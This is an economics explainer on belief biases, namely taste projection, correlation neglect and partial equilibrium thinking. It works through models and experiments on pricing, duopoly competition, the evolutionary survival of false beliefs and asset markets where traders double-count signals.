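Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato illustrate taste projection with a fitness programme whose quality people judge by how many others have joined. Someone who loves exercise thinks most people do too, so they find the number of members disappointing and conclude that the programme can't be very good. Someone who hates exercise is impressed by the same number.

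The size of the mistake is easy to work out if a product of quality $Q$ is worth $Q+t$ to a person with taste $t$. At a price of $p$, people who know the quality buy if their taste is at least $p-Q$. A later shopper sees the price and how many people bought, and uses them to estimate the taste of the buyer who was only just willing to pay. A projecting shopper puts that taste at $\lambda t+(1-\lambda)(p-Q)$ and subtracts it from the price to get the quality:

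$$\hat Q = Q+\lambda\,(p-Q-t)$$

A shopper's estimate of quality falls with their own taste for the product and rises with its price. Suppose $Q$ is 5, the price is 10, tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. A shopper with a taste of 8 estimates the quality at 4.4, and one with a taste of 2 estimates it at 5.6. At a price of 12, each estimate would be 0.4 higher. Enthusiasts underestimate quality and the others overestimate it, so at a price of 10 the product seems to be worth 12.4 to the first shopper and 7.6 to the second, when it is really worth 13 and 7.

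This makes demand too elastic. If the price falls from 10 to 9, the share of new shoppers who buy should rise from 50% to 60%, but it rises to 62.5%. The extra buyers are people who overestimate the quality.

A monopolist can exploit this by starting with a high price, which makes the product look good, and then lowering it. Suppose it has no costs and sells first to people who know the quality, and then to an equally large group who learn about it only from the first group's purchases. If shoppers learned correctly, the best price would be 7.50 in both periods. With a $\lambda$ of 0.2, the best prices are 8.35 and then 6.84. Profit rises by only about 1%, but nearly 4% of the second group pay more than the product is worth to them. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato prove the general results about inferred quality, elastic demand and falling prices. The numbers come from applying their model of projection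 to this simple case.

Correlation neglect seems to reverse these results if tastes are correlated. A shopper who thinks people's tastes are unrelated will think the buyers of a fashionable product have more varied tastes than they do, so she expects a higher price to put off only a few of them. When it puts off more, she takes this as a sign of low quality. If she likes the product herself, she also fails to see that this suggests others like it too, so she attributes too much of its popularity to quality. Demand is then less elastic than it would be if shoppers understood the correlation, and the monopolist gains by starting with a low price and raising it later. No one appears to have published an analysis of this case.

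### How strongly do people project?

Psychologists have long known that people who like something tend to think it is popular. Ross, Greene and House described this "false consensus effect" in 1977, and Marks and Miller found it in 45 studies published over the following decade. The pattern isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who knows nothing about a group except that they belong to it should treat their own taste as evidence about the others.

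Krueger and Clement tested for a real bias by telling subjects what some other people preferred. When subjects then estimated how common a preference was, they gave their own preference nearly twice the weight of an anonymous person's. Temporary feelings also affect such predictions. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe work by Van Boven and Loewenstein in which people who were thirsty from exercise were much more likely to predict that others would want water rather than food.

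Engelmann and Strobel tested whether the bias survives when people are paid to be accurate and can find out what others chose. It survived when subjects had to make even a small effort to see that information. *Knowing Me, Imagining You* (Breitmoser, 2017) reports that it disappeared only when the experimenters presented the information in a form that took almost no thought to use. Similarly, Enke and Zimmermann found that a short hint removed most of the error in correlation neglect.

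Madarász, Danz and Wang, in *The Biases of Others*, tested information projection in a setting where one side knew something the other didn't. People thought others had the same information as they did, and expected better- or worse-informed opponents to make the same mistake about them. The second finding matters because models differ on whether people anticipate projection. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that nobody notices it in others, though they acknowledge that complete naivety is probably an oversimplification. Madarász's model includes some anticipation of it.

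Breitmoser looked for projection in bids by reanalysing data from seven auction experiments with a model in which a bidder believes, with some probability, that all rivals have exactly the same signal as he does. The best-fitting probability was about 0.5, and it stayed roughly constant as bidders gained experience. The model also predicted bids better than risk aversion or cursedness did in experiments that Breitmoser had not used to estimate it.

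The earlier version of his paper, *Knowing me, imagining you* (2016), lists the bids. In first-price auctions where each bidder's value was independent, experienced bidders in groups of three typically bid 84% of their value, while theory predicts 67% for correct, risk-neutral bidders. In groups of six, they bid 89%, compared with a predicted 83%. Under Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' formula, these bids imply a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 for the groups of three and 0.3 for the groups of six. For inexperienced bidders in groups of six, the formula gives only 0.04, so no single degree of projection fits all the groups.

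Breitmoser's estimate also comes from fitting a model to bids rather than measuring what bidders believed. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues doubt that projection matters much in such experiments, because the experimenter assigns each bidder a value in money, and people have a reasonable idea of what money is worth to others. They expect larger effects with real objects, such as art or houses. They also suggest separating projection from risk aversion by asking bidders which auction format they would rather join, since projecting bidders should be indifferent.

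### When people ignore their own signal

Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020), in *Beliefs about Others*, expected to find projection and found mostly the opposite. A computer randomly picked either a dark urn, which held two dark balls and one light one, or a light urn, which held two light balls and one dark one. One participant saw a ball from the urn. The ball was put back, another participant got a ball from the same urn, and the first participant had to guess the colour of the second participant's ball.

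If both urns are equally likely, a dark ball means that the urn is dark with probability 2/3. The other person's ball is then dark with probability

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac59$$

or about 56%. Participants should therefore always guess their own colour, and the 116 students in the first treatment did so 76% of the time. Pure guessing would give 50%. When the dark urn had a 5/8 chance of being picked and the participant saw a light ball, the right guess was still light, though only just, with a probability of 52%. Only 36% of guesses were light.

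Stated beliefs showed the neglect more clearly. When the urns were equally likely, roughly 70% of participants said the other ball had exactly a 50% chance of matching the colour of their own, as if they had learned nothing from their own ball. Some explained that nothing had changed because their ball had gone back into the urn.

Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff then tried to help participants in a second treatment with 58 students and a third with 54. They demonstrated the procedure with real balls and bags, asked participants to explain their reasoning, and had them practise with several balls from one urn. None of this made much difference. Asking people to state probabilities raised the share of correct guesses by only 5 to 8 percentage points, and never above 82%.

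The participants missed that both balls depend on the same urn. This is close to neglecting the link between one's own signal and a rival's, but it is a more basic mistake than the one in He and Libgober's duopoly. The two balls are independent once the urn is fixed, so their *conditional* correlation is zero. In the duopoly, the neglecting firm understands the equivalent point, that strong demand raises both firms' signals, and overlooks only the errors that the firms share.

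Fehrler and colleagues' result may differ from the false-consensus tests because people were asked to predict different things. People can easily imagine someone else sharing their taste, but to predict another person's coloured ball from their own, they have to reason about the urn. A firm's private estimate of demand seems more like the ball. If so, firms may be more likely to underestimate than to exaggerate how closely a rival's information resembles their own, but nobody has tested this on firms.

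### Can one person make both mistakes?

A trader can make both mistakes at once, because they can concern different correlations. She might neglect the correlation among her own sources by treating three reports that quote the same analyst as independent, and project her information onto rivals by assuming that every competitor has read those reports.

Correlation neglect can produce something that looks like projection bias. In the earlier example of four signals with an average of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, someone who accounts for the correlation estimates the state at 0.62, while a neglecter estimates it at 0.80. Now suppose a rival has one signal, whose error is independent of those four. The best forecast of that signal is one's estimate of the state, so the neglecter expects the rival to have seen 0.80 when she should expect 0.62. She overestimates how far the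 rival will agree with her because she is too confident in her own estimate, even though she has no mistaken belief about the rival's information.

This depends on where the rival's signal comes from. If its error has the same correlation of 0.5 with each of hers, the correct forecast is 0.92. Someone who treats all five signals as independent still expects 0.80, so in this case she underestimates how similar the rival's signal will be to her own.

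Neglect can also explain the false consensus effect. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite a model by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which people mostly meet others like themselves but overlook this, and so overestimate how common their own tastes are. These people treat a group of similar people as a random sample, which is close to treating dependent signals as independent.

None of the experiments described here measured both projection bias and correlation neglect in the same people. Fehrler and colleagues' participants had one ball each, so they had no sources of their own to double-count, and Enke and Zimmermann's subjects didn't have to predict what anyone else knew. Some of Fehrler and colleagues' participants answered 50%, which comes from ignoring one's own ball, while a smaller group answered about 67%, which is too high and implies certainty about the urn. So both kinds of error about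 other people can appear in one group doing the same task. To see whether these errors go together with double-counting, an experimenter could give people Enke and Zimmermann's messages and then ask them to predict another subject's estimate.

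## Which of the two errors earns more, and against whom?

A firm earns more with projection bias than with correlation neglect when its rivals have correct beliefs, but firms that all make the same error earn more if that error is correlation neglect. Both errors concern the link between a firm's own signal and its rival's. These results hold only if firms have to learn the price sensitivity $r$ from prices. If they already know $r$, both rankings reverse.

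An error can raise a firm's profit only by changing what its rival does, because a firm with correct beliefs already makes the best choice given the rival's behavior.

### An evolutionary test for beliefs

He and Libgober compare the errors by asking which beliefs would spread if people copied the firms that earn the most. They start with a market of "residents", who all hold one belief about $\kappa$, and add a few "entrants" who hold another. Each firm keeps its belief about $\kappa$ and learns $r$ from its own experience. The comparison uses the firms' actual average profits, which may differ from what the firms expect. He and Libgober call the residents' belief evolutionarily fragile if the entrants earn more, because the entrants' belief can then spread, and evolutionarily stable otherwise.

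The result depends on whom the entrants meet. He and Libgober describe this with matching assortativity, written $\lambda$. A firm meets a rival of its own kind with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise meets a random firm from the whole market. A handful of entrants will therefore face almost only residents if $\lambda$ is 0, and only each other if it is 1. High assortativity could arise if firms that learned the trade from the same consultant also sold in the same towns.

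The table shows the average profit per day in the earlier example, where both variances are 1, $r^*$ is 1 and $\kappa^*$ is 0.3. The figures come from applying He and Libgober's formulas to that example.

| Perceived $\kappa$ | Learns $r$, meets correct rivals | Learns $r$, meets its own kind | Knows $r$, meets correct rivals | Knows $r$, meets its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete neglect) | 0.09538 | 0.09574 | 0.09549 | 0.09493 |
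| 0.2 | 0.09541 | 0.09563 | 0.09548 | 0.09514 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.09545 | 0.09545 | 0.09545 | 0.09545 |
| 0.4 | 0.09548 | 0.09515 | 0.09533 | 0.09586 |
| 0.6 | 0.09547 | 0.09441 | 0.09473 | 0.09660 |
| 1 (extreme projection) | 0.09539 | 0.09382 | 0.09391 | 0.09690 |

### Against correct rivals, a little projection pays

A firm with projection bias that learns $r$ underestimates it, so it responds more strongly to its signal than a correct firm does. A correct rival that knows this does best to respond less strongly to its own signal. On good days, the biased firm then sells more, and at a better price than if the rival had not weakened its response.

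A Stackelberg leader has the same advantage, because it chooses its output first and produces a lot, which leads the follower to produce less. In He and Libgober's model the firms choose at the same time, but the biased firm's false belief has the same effect as moving first, because the rival can count on the firm to act on it.

He and Libgober show in Proposition 4 that under uniform matching ($\lambda = 0$), a small enough projection bias always earns more than correct beliefs, and a small correlation neglect always earns less. In the example, projection is most profitable at a $\kappa$ of about 0.47. Above about 0.66, the firm earns less than it would with correct beliefs, because it produces so much that the rival's cut in output no longer makes up for the lower price.

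A biased firm gains far less from its error than its rival loses. When a firm with a perceived $\kappa$ of 0.4 competes against one with correct beliefs, it earns 0.00003 more than it would if both had correct beliefs, and its rival earns 0.00033 less.

### Among firms with the same error, neglect pays

If entrants meet only each other, the most profitable belief is one that makes both hold back. Correlation neglect makes firms that learn $r$ hold back, which brings them closer to maximising their joint profit. By Proposition 5, more neglect always raises profit in this case, down to $\kappa = 0$.

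In the example, complete neglect raises both firms' profits by 0.3%. Full cooperation would raise them by 1.6%, to 0.09699.

Most real markets lie somewhere between the two extremes, and He and Libgober give a general condition that covers them. For the duopoly, it leads to a simple rule. Let $k$ be the amount by which a correct firm lowers its aggression when its rival raises its own by one unit. From the best-response formula,

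$$k = \frac{r^*\psi(\kappa^*)}{2(1+r^*)}$$

A small projection bias is profitable if $\lambda$ is below $k$, and a small neglect is profitable if $\lambda$ is above it. In the example $k$ is 0.144, so neglect does better when more than about one in seven of an entrant's matches are with its own kind. Since $k$ is always less than one half, neglect always does better if at least half of an entrant's matches are with its own kind.

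The belief that spreads may leave everyone worse off. Suppose firms meet at random and can either be correct or have a perceived $\kappa$ of 0.4:

| | Rival is correct | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of a correct firm | 0.09545 | 0.09512 |
| Profit of a projecting firm | 0.09548 | 0.09515 |

A firm that projects earns more whatever its rival believes, but two projecting firms earn less than two correct ones, as in a prisoner's dilemma with beliefs in place of choices. In a market of complete neglecters, each firm earns 0.09574, more than in a market of correct firms. But a correct newcomer to that market would earn 0.09580, so neglect would not last if firms met at random.

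### The gains are tiny

A firm that normally earns €1 million a year would gain about €360 a year from a perceived $\kappa$ of 0.4 when it faces correct rivals. If each belief's share of the market grew in proportion to its holders' profits, a small group of such firms would need about 1,900 generations to double its share. Luck would matter far more in the meantime, since a price noise variance of 0.5 alone gives a firm's daily profit a standard deviation of 0.22, more than 6,000 times the gain.

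This is not because a $\kappa$ of 0.4 is a poor choice. The most that any commitment can add to a firm's profit against a correct rival, as a fraction of what a correct firm earns, is

$$\frac{k^4}{1-2k^2}$$

The gain is 0.045% in the example. The fourth power makes it very small unless the rival backs down a lot. With an $r^*$ of 3 it is 0.24%, and with the example's signals it stays below 0.84% however large $r^*$ is. As $k$ approaches one half, the gain approaches 12.5%, which is the first mover's advantage in the textbook case with no private information and a constant cost per unit.

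The sign of these effects is therefore a poor guide to whether selection would matter in a real industry. Fixed costs would make the percentage differences larger, because they reduce everyone's profit by the same amount, but they would have to take nearly all of that profit before a gain of 0.04% became noticeable.

### What changes when firms know the price sensitivity

The last two columns of the first table show the reversal. A firm that neglects correlation and knows $r$ is more aggressive than a correct one, so it benefits when correct rivals back down. With complete neglect it earns 0.09549, almost exactly what a first mover would earn. Projection makes firms that know $r$ less aggressive, so it raises their profits when they compete only with each other.

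He and Libgober state in Proposition 6 that correct beliefs are then stable against a small projection bias under uniform matching, and against neglect under perfectly assortative matching. The August 2022 version prints the symbol for an overestimated $\kappa$ in both halves of the proposition, but the second must be a misprint for the underestimated one. Firms that know $r$, perceive a $\kappa$ of 0.4 and meet only each other earn 0.09586, which is more than firms with correct beliefs earn, so correct beliefs can't be stable against that error.

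This might suggest that learning only decides which error wins. But learning has an advantage of its own if $r^*$ differs from one market to another. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0, which means that output doesn't affect the price, or 3. The table shows what four kinds of entrant earn against correct residents:

| Entrant | Profit if $r^*$ is 0 | Profit if $r^*$ is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, learns $r$ | 0.2500 | 0.04223 |
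| Always believes $r$ is 0 | 0.2500 | −0.514 |
| Always believes $r$ is 3, right about $\kappa$ | 0.0164 | 0.04223 |
| Perceived $\kappa$ of 0.4, learns $r$ | 0.2500 | 0.04229 |

No fixed belief about $r$ and $\kappa$ beats a correct firm here, because a belief that is slightly wrong in a profitable way in one market is badly wrong in the other. But the projecting learner adjusts its estimate of $r$ to each market. If $r^*$ is 0, it learns this and produces the same output as a correct firm. If $r^*$ is 3, it underestimates $r$, so it is a little more aggressive than a correct firm and earns slightly more.

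Proposition 7 states this generally. If $r^*$ can be as high as 3 or more, there is some distribution of its values under which correct beliefs are stable against every fixed belief. A projection bias combined with learning still beats correct beliefs, whatever the distribution. (The exception is a market where $r^*$ is certain to be 0. Everyone then earns the same, because no firm's output affects anyone else.)

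### Other false beliefs that work as commitments

He and Libgober have since split their work into two papers. The September 2025 paper contains the general theory and covers only uniform matching. The duopoly with correlated signals is now in the companion paper, where they still find that exaggerating the correlation helps firms that learn $r$ and harms those that know it.

The general paper uses the simpler duopoly described earlier, in which firms learn the demand intercept $\beta$ but not $r$. The commitment is much more valuable there. Suppose $\beta$ exceeds the cost of making a unit by 12 and $r^*$ is 1. Two correct firms produce 4 units each and earn 16 each. If an entrant believes $r$ is 0.5, it produces 6 units and its correct rival cuts back to 3. The rival then earns 9 and the entrant earns 18, which is the full first-mover profit and the most it could earn with any belief.

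The same formulas give the opposite result when firms compete only with others that share their belief. Two firms that both believe $r$ is 2 produce 3 units each and earn 18 each, the most they could earn together. So in this market too, underestimating $r$ raises a firm's profit against correct rivals, while overestimating it raises profits among firms that share the error.

An even cruder mistake does equally well. He and Libgober describe an entrant with an "illusion of control", who thinks that the price depends only on its own output. If the price it expects at each output happens to match the price after a correct rival's best response, the entrant will choose the first mover's output without thinking about the rival.

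Other economists have found similar advantages in different errors. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020), Heller and Winter study players with distorted beliefs about what their opponents will do. Each player responds as well as possible to the distorted belief, and in equilibrium no player would gain from a different distortion. A firm that neglects correlation but knows $r$ is close to this case, because its only mistake is about its rival's output. The learning firm's mistake is more constrained, because its view of $r$ has to fit the prices it sees.

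Berman and Heller's *Naive Analytics* (2022) considers firms that may use crude methods to estimate how customers respond to prices and advertising. In equilibrium, these firms underestimate how sensitive customers are to price, so they charge too much. If rivals respond to a higher price by raising their own, as they often do when firms compete on price, all the firms earn more than they would with accurate estimates. They all earn less if rivals move the opposite way, as in the quantity competition here.

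The best-known example is Kyle and Wang's (1997) *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, which models two traders with private information about the same asset. A trader who overestimates the accuracy of her information trades more aggressively, and her rival trades less to avoid pushing the price too far. For some parameter values, she earns more than her rational rival and more than she would if she were rational. Two investment funds can then end up in a prisoner's dilemma in which both hire overconfident managers.

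Kyle and Wang's result is relevant to correlation neglect because a trader who double-counts her own signals also overestimates their accuracy. Neglecting the correlation among her own signals could therefore help her for the same reason that projection helps a firm, even though neglecting the correlation with a rival's signal hurts a firm that learns $r$.

### Do rivals have to recognise the biased firm?

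As with any commitment, a biased firm gains from a correct rival's retreat only if the rival knows the firm is unusually aggressive. A rival that treats it like any other firm won't back down, and the biased firm produces too much.

He and Libgober assume that firms can tell which group a rival belongs to. Their example is hedge funds, which advertise their investment philosophies to clients. A fund that looks for patterns in past prices can recognise one that believes markets are efficient, even if it doesn't understand or adopt that fund's methods.

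They also accept that the assumption matters. If firms could not recognise one another and there was only one kind of market, no entrant could do strictly better than correct residents, because both groups would face the same mix of opponents and the correct firms would already be responding to that mix as well as possible.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models people who meet at random to play a game, where each sees the other's preferences always, never or with some probability. If they never see them, evolution leads to an ordinary Nash equilibrium. But some equilibria that are stable in that case become unstable if there is even a small chance that people see each other's preferences.

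The result for the duopoly is much the same. Suppose a correct rival recognises the entrant with probability $p$ and otherwise takes it for a resident. In the example, an entrant with a perceived $\kappa$ of 0.4 breaks even when $p$ is a little over one quarter. A smaller bias requires a lower $p$, and for any $p$ above zero, a small enough projection bias is profitable. But the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to $p^2$, and is about 0.011% when $p$ is one half.

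A rival would also find it hard to recognise so small a bias. The firm with a $\kappa$ of 0.4 is only about 1.2% more aggressive than a correct one. A rival that saw only daily output figures would need about 14,000 days of them, or 39 years, to detect the difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors). Recognition is more plausible if a firm's reputation or public statements reveal the bias, or if the bias is large, but large biases are no longer profitable.

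In *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2025), players are also wrong about how biased their opponent is. In the duopoly, such a mistake would matter only if it led the rival to misjudge the firm's aggression, which is all the rival needs to know to choose its own.

The objection does not apply when neglectful firms compete with each other. Each firm gains because its rival's own mistake restrains that rival, and neither has to persuade the other to back down. If firms never recognise each other, a small neglect is profitable whenever $\lambda$ is above zero. The case for neglect is therefore stronger in one respect, but it requires neglecters to meet each other more often than they would by chance.

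The firms in He and Libgober's model also meet a new random rival each period, so the model leaves out a strategy that is possible in a long-running duopoly. There, a correct firm might refuse to back down for a while, at some cost to itself, to discourage its rival from being aggressive.

### Errors without a rival

A firm with no competitors has nobody to influence, so a false belief can't help it in this way. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober show that someone making decisions alone does at least as well in the long run with a correct model as with a wrong one, if the data can reveal the truth. They note that Blume and Easley reached a similar conclusion about markets in which traders take prices as given and the outcome is efficient.

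Even so, errors can survive when people decide alone. In *Which Misperceptions Persist?* (2023), Fudenberg and Lanzani model generations of people who learn from their predecessors' data. In their model, beliefs that lead to better actions become more common, so a wrong belief can last if the alternatives that fit the data better lead to worse actions. Fudenberg and Lanzani also consider what happens when a few people drop an assumption such as independence, which complete neglecters make.

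Their newcomers keep all the possibilities the old model allowed and add some more. He and Libgober show that adding possibilities in this way can't beat correct beliefs in a game. In the simple duopoly, entrants who consider more values of $r$ than the residents do can settle on the true one, behave like the residents and earn the same. To do better than a correct firm, an entrant has to rule out something the correct firm considers possible.

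Frick, Iijima and Ishii, whom He and Libgober also discuss, compare how fast people learn. Someone who has a correct model but is unsure of its details can learn more slowly than someone with a biased model, so a bias might be profitable for a while even if it isn't in the long run.

A correct model doesn't guarantee correct beliefs either. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies a decision-maker who values information about demand and sets prices partly to learn about it. A decision-maker who starts out fairly sure of certain wrong beliefs will still very probably keep them, unless infinitely patient. One of the paper's applications is a monopolist setting prices.

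The correct firms in He and Libgober avoid this trap because their signals make them change their output every day, and those changes reveal $r$ to anyone who is right about $\kappa$. In a market where firms rarely change what they do, even a firm that is right about $\kappa$ could be wrong about $r$, and the comparison between biased and correct firms would be less clear.

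## Why do traders who double-count signals trade more aggressively, and does the market correct them?

Traders who double-count their own signals trade more aggressively because they overestimate the gap between the asset's value and its price, and are too sure of their estimate. Trading with other people doesn't reliably correct these mistakes. In a laboratory market, prices were about as distorted as individuals' beliefs. In theory, the errors can cancel in a large market, but not if most traders' signals come from the same source.

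### How much a trader buys

Suppose a trader expects an asset to be worth $E$, with a variance of $V$ around that figure, and can buy it at a price $P$. If she buys $X$ units, her average gain is $X(E-P)$ and the variance of her gain is $X^2V$. The standard model of a risk-averse trader subtracts a penalty for risk, $\tfrac12 AX^2V$, from the average gain, where $A$ measures how much she dislikes risk. One more unit adds $E-P$ to the average gain and $AXV$ to the penalty, so she should stop buying when the two are equal:

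$$X = \frac{E-P}{A\,V}$$

A negative $X$ means that she sells the asset short.

Correlation neglect changes both $E$ and $V$. In the earlier example, four signals average 1, each signal's error has a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. The asset's value has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and $A$ is 1.

| | Expected value | Perceived variance | Position at a price of 0 | Position at a price of 0.7 |
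|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trader | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.6 | −0.22 |
| Neglecter | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.50 |

At a price of 0, the neglecter buys 2.5 times as much as she should. She also overstates the precision of her signals by a factor of 2.5, and these two factors are always equal when the price is at the prior mean. Most of the excess comes from overconfidence, meaning that she underestimates the variance. She would buy 3.1 units if she were wrong only about the variance, and 2.1 if she were wrong only about the expected value. At a price of 0.7, she buys when she should sell.

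The trader who neglects the correlation would have done better to stay out of the market. After the penalty for risk, the correct position at a price of 0 is worth 0.49 to her, but the position she takes is worth −0.62. In this model, any position more than twice the best size is worse than no position.

The duopoly works differently because a neglecting firm there has only one signal, so it estimates demand correctly, and it holds back if it has to learn the price sensitivity. A small trader takes the price as given, so she has no price sensitivity to misjudge and nothing offsets her aggression. (A large trader can gain from overconfidence if rivals back down, as in Kyle and Wang's model.)

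The trader can also learn more from her records than the firm can from its own. The neglecting firm's prices fit its beliefs exactly, but the neglecting trader expects an average squared error of 0.20 in her forecasts and gets 0.44. After comparing about 27 forecasts with the assets' actual values, she would have reasonable evidence (two standard errors) that she was overconfident.

### What happens to the price

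A position of 4 units is calculated on the assumption that the price doesn't react. If everyone in the market sees the same four signals, their buying raises the price until purchases equal sales. When all traders are equally risk-averse and one trader's purchase is always another's sale, the price is an average of their expected values, weighted by $1/V$.

Traders who neglect the correlation get disproportionate weight in the price because they underestimate the variance and so trade more. If half of the traders neglect it, they get about two thirds of the weight, and the price is 0.74 instead of the correct 0.62. If a tenth do, they get 18% of the weight, and the price is 0.65. Traders who account for the correlation sell at these prices, but they stop before the price falls to 0.62 because the asset's value is uncertain and each further sale adds to their risk.

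### Enke and Zimmermann's asset market

Enke and Zimmermann tested whether trading removes the error by turning their estimation task into a market. They divided 288 subjects into 36 groups of four buyers and four sellers, who stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, the group traded one asset whose value was the true number from the earlier task, and everyone in the group saw the same four messages about that number. Half of the groups saw independent signals, while the other half saw the correlated messages that partly repeated computer A's signal.

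Subjects had five minutes to think and write down an estimate, then four minutes to trade. Each seller started the round with four assets, and each buyer had enough money for roughly three to six. Buyers and sellers posted offers that the other side could accept, and each new offer had to improve on the last. After each round, the subjects learned the asset's true value and their own profit. At the end, the experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen round.

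If people handled the correlation properly, both kinds of market should have had the same prices. The table shows the market price, taken from the last trade, for six of the ten rounds.

| True value | Correct estimate | Double-counter's estimate | Median price, independent messages | Median price, correlated messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.75 | 9.88 | 8.35 | 9.05 |
| 88 | 71.25 | 96.63 | 86.50 | 93.45 |
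| 732 | 853 | 709 | 820 | 737 |
| 7,338 | 8,605 | 9,277 | 9,124 | 8,999 |
| 10,000 | 7,232 | 4,888 | 7,575 | 6,250 |
| 46,422 | 38,911 | 25,625 | 41,000 | 35,000 |

Prices in the correlated and uncorrelated markets differed in the direction expected from double-counting in nine of ten rounds, all but the one with a true value of 7,338. The differences ranged from 4% to 18%. Seven were significant at the 5% level and the other two at the 10% level. Assets in the correlated markets were too expensive when A's signal was high and too cheap when it was low. Prices in the uncorrelated markets were themselves above the correct estimate in eight rounds, so comparing the two kinds of market is more informative than measuring the distance from the correct estimate.

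On a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is full double-counting, a typical price in the correlated markets was a little over 0.5. Subjects' written estimates from before trading account for the whole difference between the two kinds of market. Within the correlated markets, prices were also more distorted where the marginal traders (the buyer and seller whose estimates are closest to the market-clearing price) double-counted more.

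Individual trades followed the same pattern. When the error made assets look less valuable, a full double-counter finished the round with about 1.5 fewer assets than a trader who didn't make the error. When the error made assets look more valuable, the double-counter held about 0.6 more, or 0.3 more after allowing for differences such as age, income and school grades. Full double-counters bought when prices were too high and sold when they were too low, but this cost them only about 1% of the value of what they started with. Losses that small are unlikely to drive people out of a market or make them rethink their methods.

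### Why trading did not remove the error

Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 working paper finds that market prices were as biased as the estimates of people who worked alone. The comparison is imprecise, however, and trading could have removed half of the error without a clear effect in the data. The error also seems to have persisted, since neither prices nor beliefs moved toward the correct values over the ten rounds, and prices in the two kinds of market still differed in the last round (p = 0.03).

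In principle, one trader who read the messages correctly could have taught the rest of the group. A seller who thinks an asset is worth 10 and sees every buyer offering 20 has good reason to check her calculation. Enke and Zimmermann suggest that subjects overlooked what other people's offers revealed, or were too confident in their own reading of the messages.

About 3.8 of the eight people in each group processed the messages roughly correctly. These traders could also have moved the price by trading heavily, but the rules made this difficult because buyers could not sell, sellers could not buy, and each person could trade only a few assets. They still traded less than the rules allowed. When assets were too cheap, they ended up with only 7.7 of the group's 16 assets on average, perhaps because they didn't want to put all their money into something whose value was uncertain.

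Real markets allow short selling and attract large professional investors, so they might correct prices more than these small groups did. In the 2013 paper's model, double-counters perceive the same variance as correct traders, although their actual errors are larger. The experiment therefore mainly tests the effect of wrong expected values, and doesn't test the overconfidence that causes most of the excess trading in the four-signal example.

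### Counting the same news again through the price

Everyone in the Bonn markets had the same information, so a trader who reasoned correctly had nothing to learn from the price. In most markets, some traders know things that others don't, and the others try to infer them from the price. In *Expectations and Learning from Prices*, Bastianello and Fontanier (2024) show how this inference can lead people to count one piece of news several times even if they have no signals of their own, a mistake they call partial equilibrium thinking.

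Their example is a trader who sees Apple's share price rise without knowing why. She guesses that better-informed people have had good news, and she buys. Many other uninformed traders make the same guess and buy too, which pushes the price up further. She forgets about them, attributes the whole rise to news, and concludes that the news was better than it was.

In the model, a fraction of traders see a signal about an asset's value and the rest see only the price. Suppose half are informed, the value has a prior mean of 0, the value and the signal's error both have a variance of 1, and $A$ is 1. After a signal of 1, everyone should expect a value of 0.5, and that should be the price.

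Each uninformed trader thinks that the other uninformed traders ignore the price and keep expecting a value of 0. If that were true, a signal of $s$ would move the price to $s/3$, so she multiplies the price by 3 to work out the signal. The feedback is easiest to follow if the price moves in steps:

1. The informed traders buy, and the price rises to 0.33. The uninformed traders infer a signal of 1, which is correct.
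2. They buy as well, and the price rises to 0.50. This is the right price, but each of them thinks that only the informed half has been buying, so they now infer a signal of 1.5.
3. They buy more, and the price rises to 0.63. They infer a signal of 1.9 and the price goes to 0.72.

From then on, each rise is three quarters as large as the one before, and the price settles at 1, twice what it should be. By then, the uninformed traders believe the signal was 3. They each own one unit, bought from informed traders who know the asset is overpriced.

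This also explains why their demand slopes upward, meaning that they buy more as the price rises. A higher price makes the asset more expensive, but it also makes the inferred news better. An uninformed trader who sees a price of $P$ infers a signal of $3P$ and expects a value of $1.5P$. The perceived variance is 0.5, so the position formula gives

$$X = \frac{1.5P-P}{0.5} = P$$

If she understood that the others were also learning from the price, she would infer a signal of $2P$ and expect the asset to be worth $P$. She would think it fairly priced at any price, so she wouldn't trade.

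The mistake grows quickly as the share of informed traders falls. In the table, the other numbers stay the same, with the signal at 1 and the correct price at 0.50.

| Share of traders who are informed | Signal that the others infer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 45% | 6.37 | 1.98 |

If fewer than about 41% of traders are informed, each rise in the price causes a larger one, and the market has no stable price. Total demand then slopes upward, whereas in the stable cases only the uninformed traders' demand does. Bastianello and Fontanier focus on the stable cases because evidence from real markets suggests total demand usually slopes downward. They also note that the further the price moves from the asset's value, the more a trader can earn by becoming informed. If information isn't too expensive, enough traders buy it to keep the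 market stable.

Partial equilibrium thinking and double-counting one's own signals both make people overreact to news, but they lead to opposite responses to price changes. In the four-signal example, when the price rises by 1, a trader who double-counts cuts her position by 5 units, while a correct trader cuts hers by 2.6. The first trader cuts more because she is surer of what the asset is worth. Partial equilibrium thinkers instead buy when the price rises. An economist could therefore, in principle, tell the two errors apart by watching how a group of traders responds to price changes.

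### Traders who learn too little from prices

Other economists assume the opposite mistake. Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2019) model traders who ignore some or all of the information in prices. Bastianello and Fontanier point out that this makes the reaction to news too weak, and that it creates no feedback, because these traders' beliefs don't rise with the price.

In the example with half of the traders informed, uninformed traders who ignore the price keep expecting a value of 0. They sell to the informed traders, and the price stops at 0.33. The same news therefore moves the price to 0.33 if the uninformed traders ignore the price, 0.50 if they understand it and 1 if they overinterpret it. Ignoring the price and overinterpreting it both produce trade that wouldn't happen if everyone understood it, so high trading volume doesn't show which mistake people are making.

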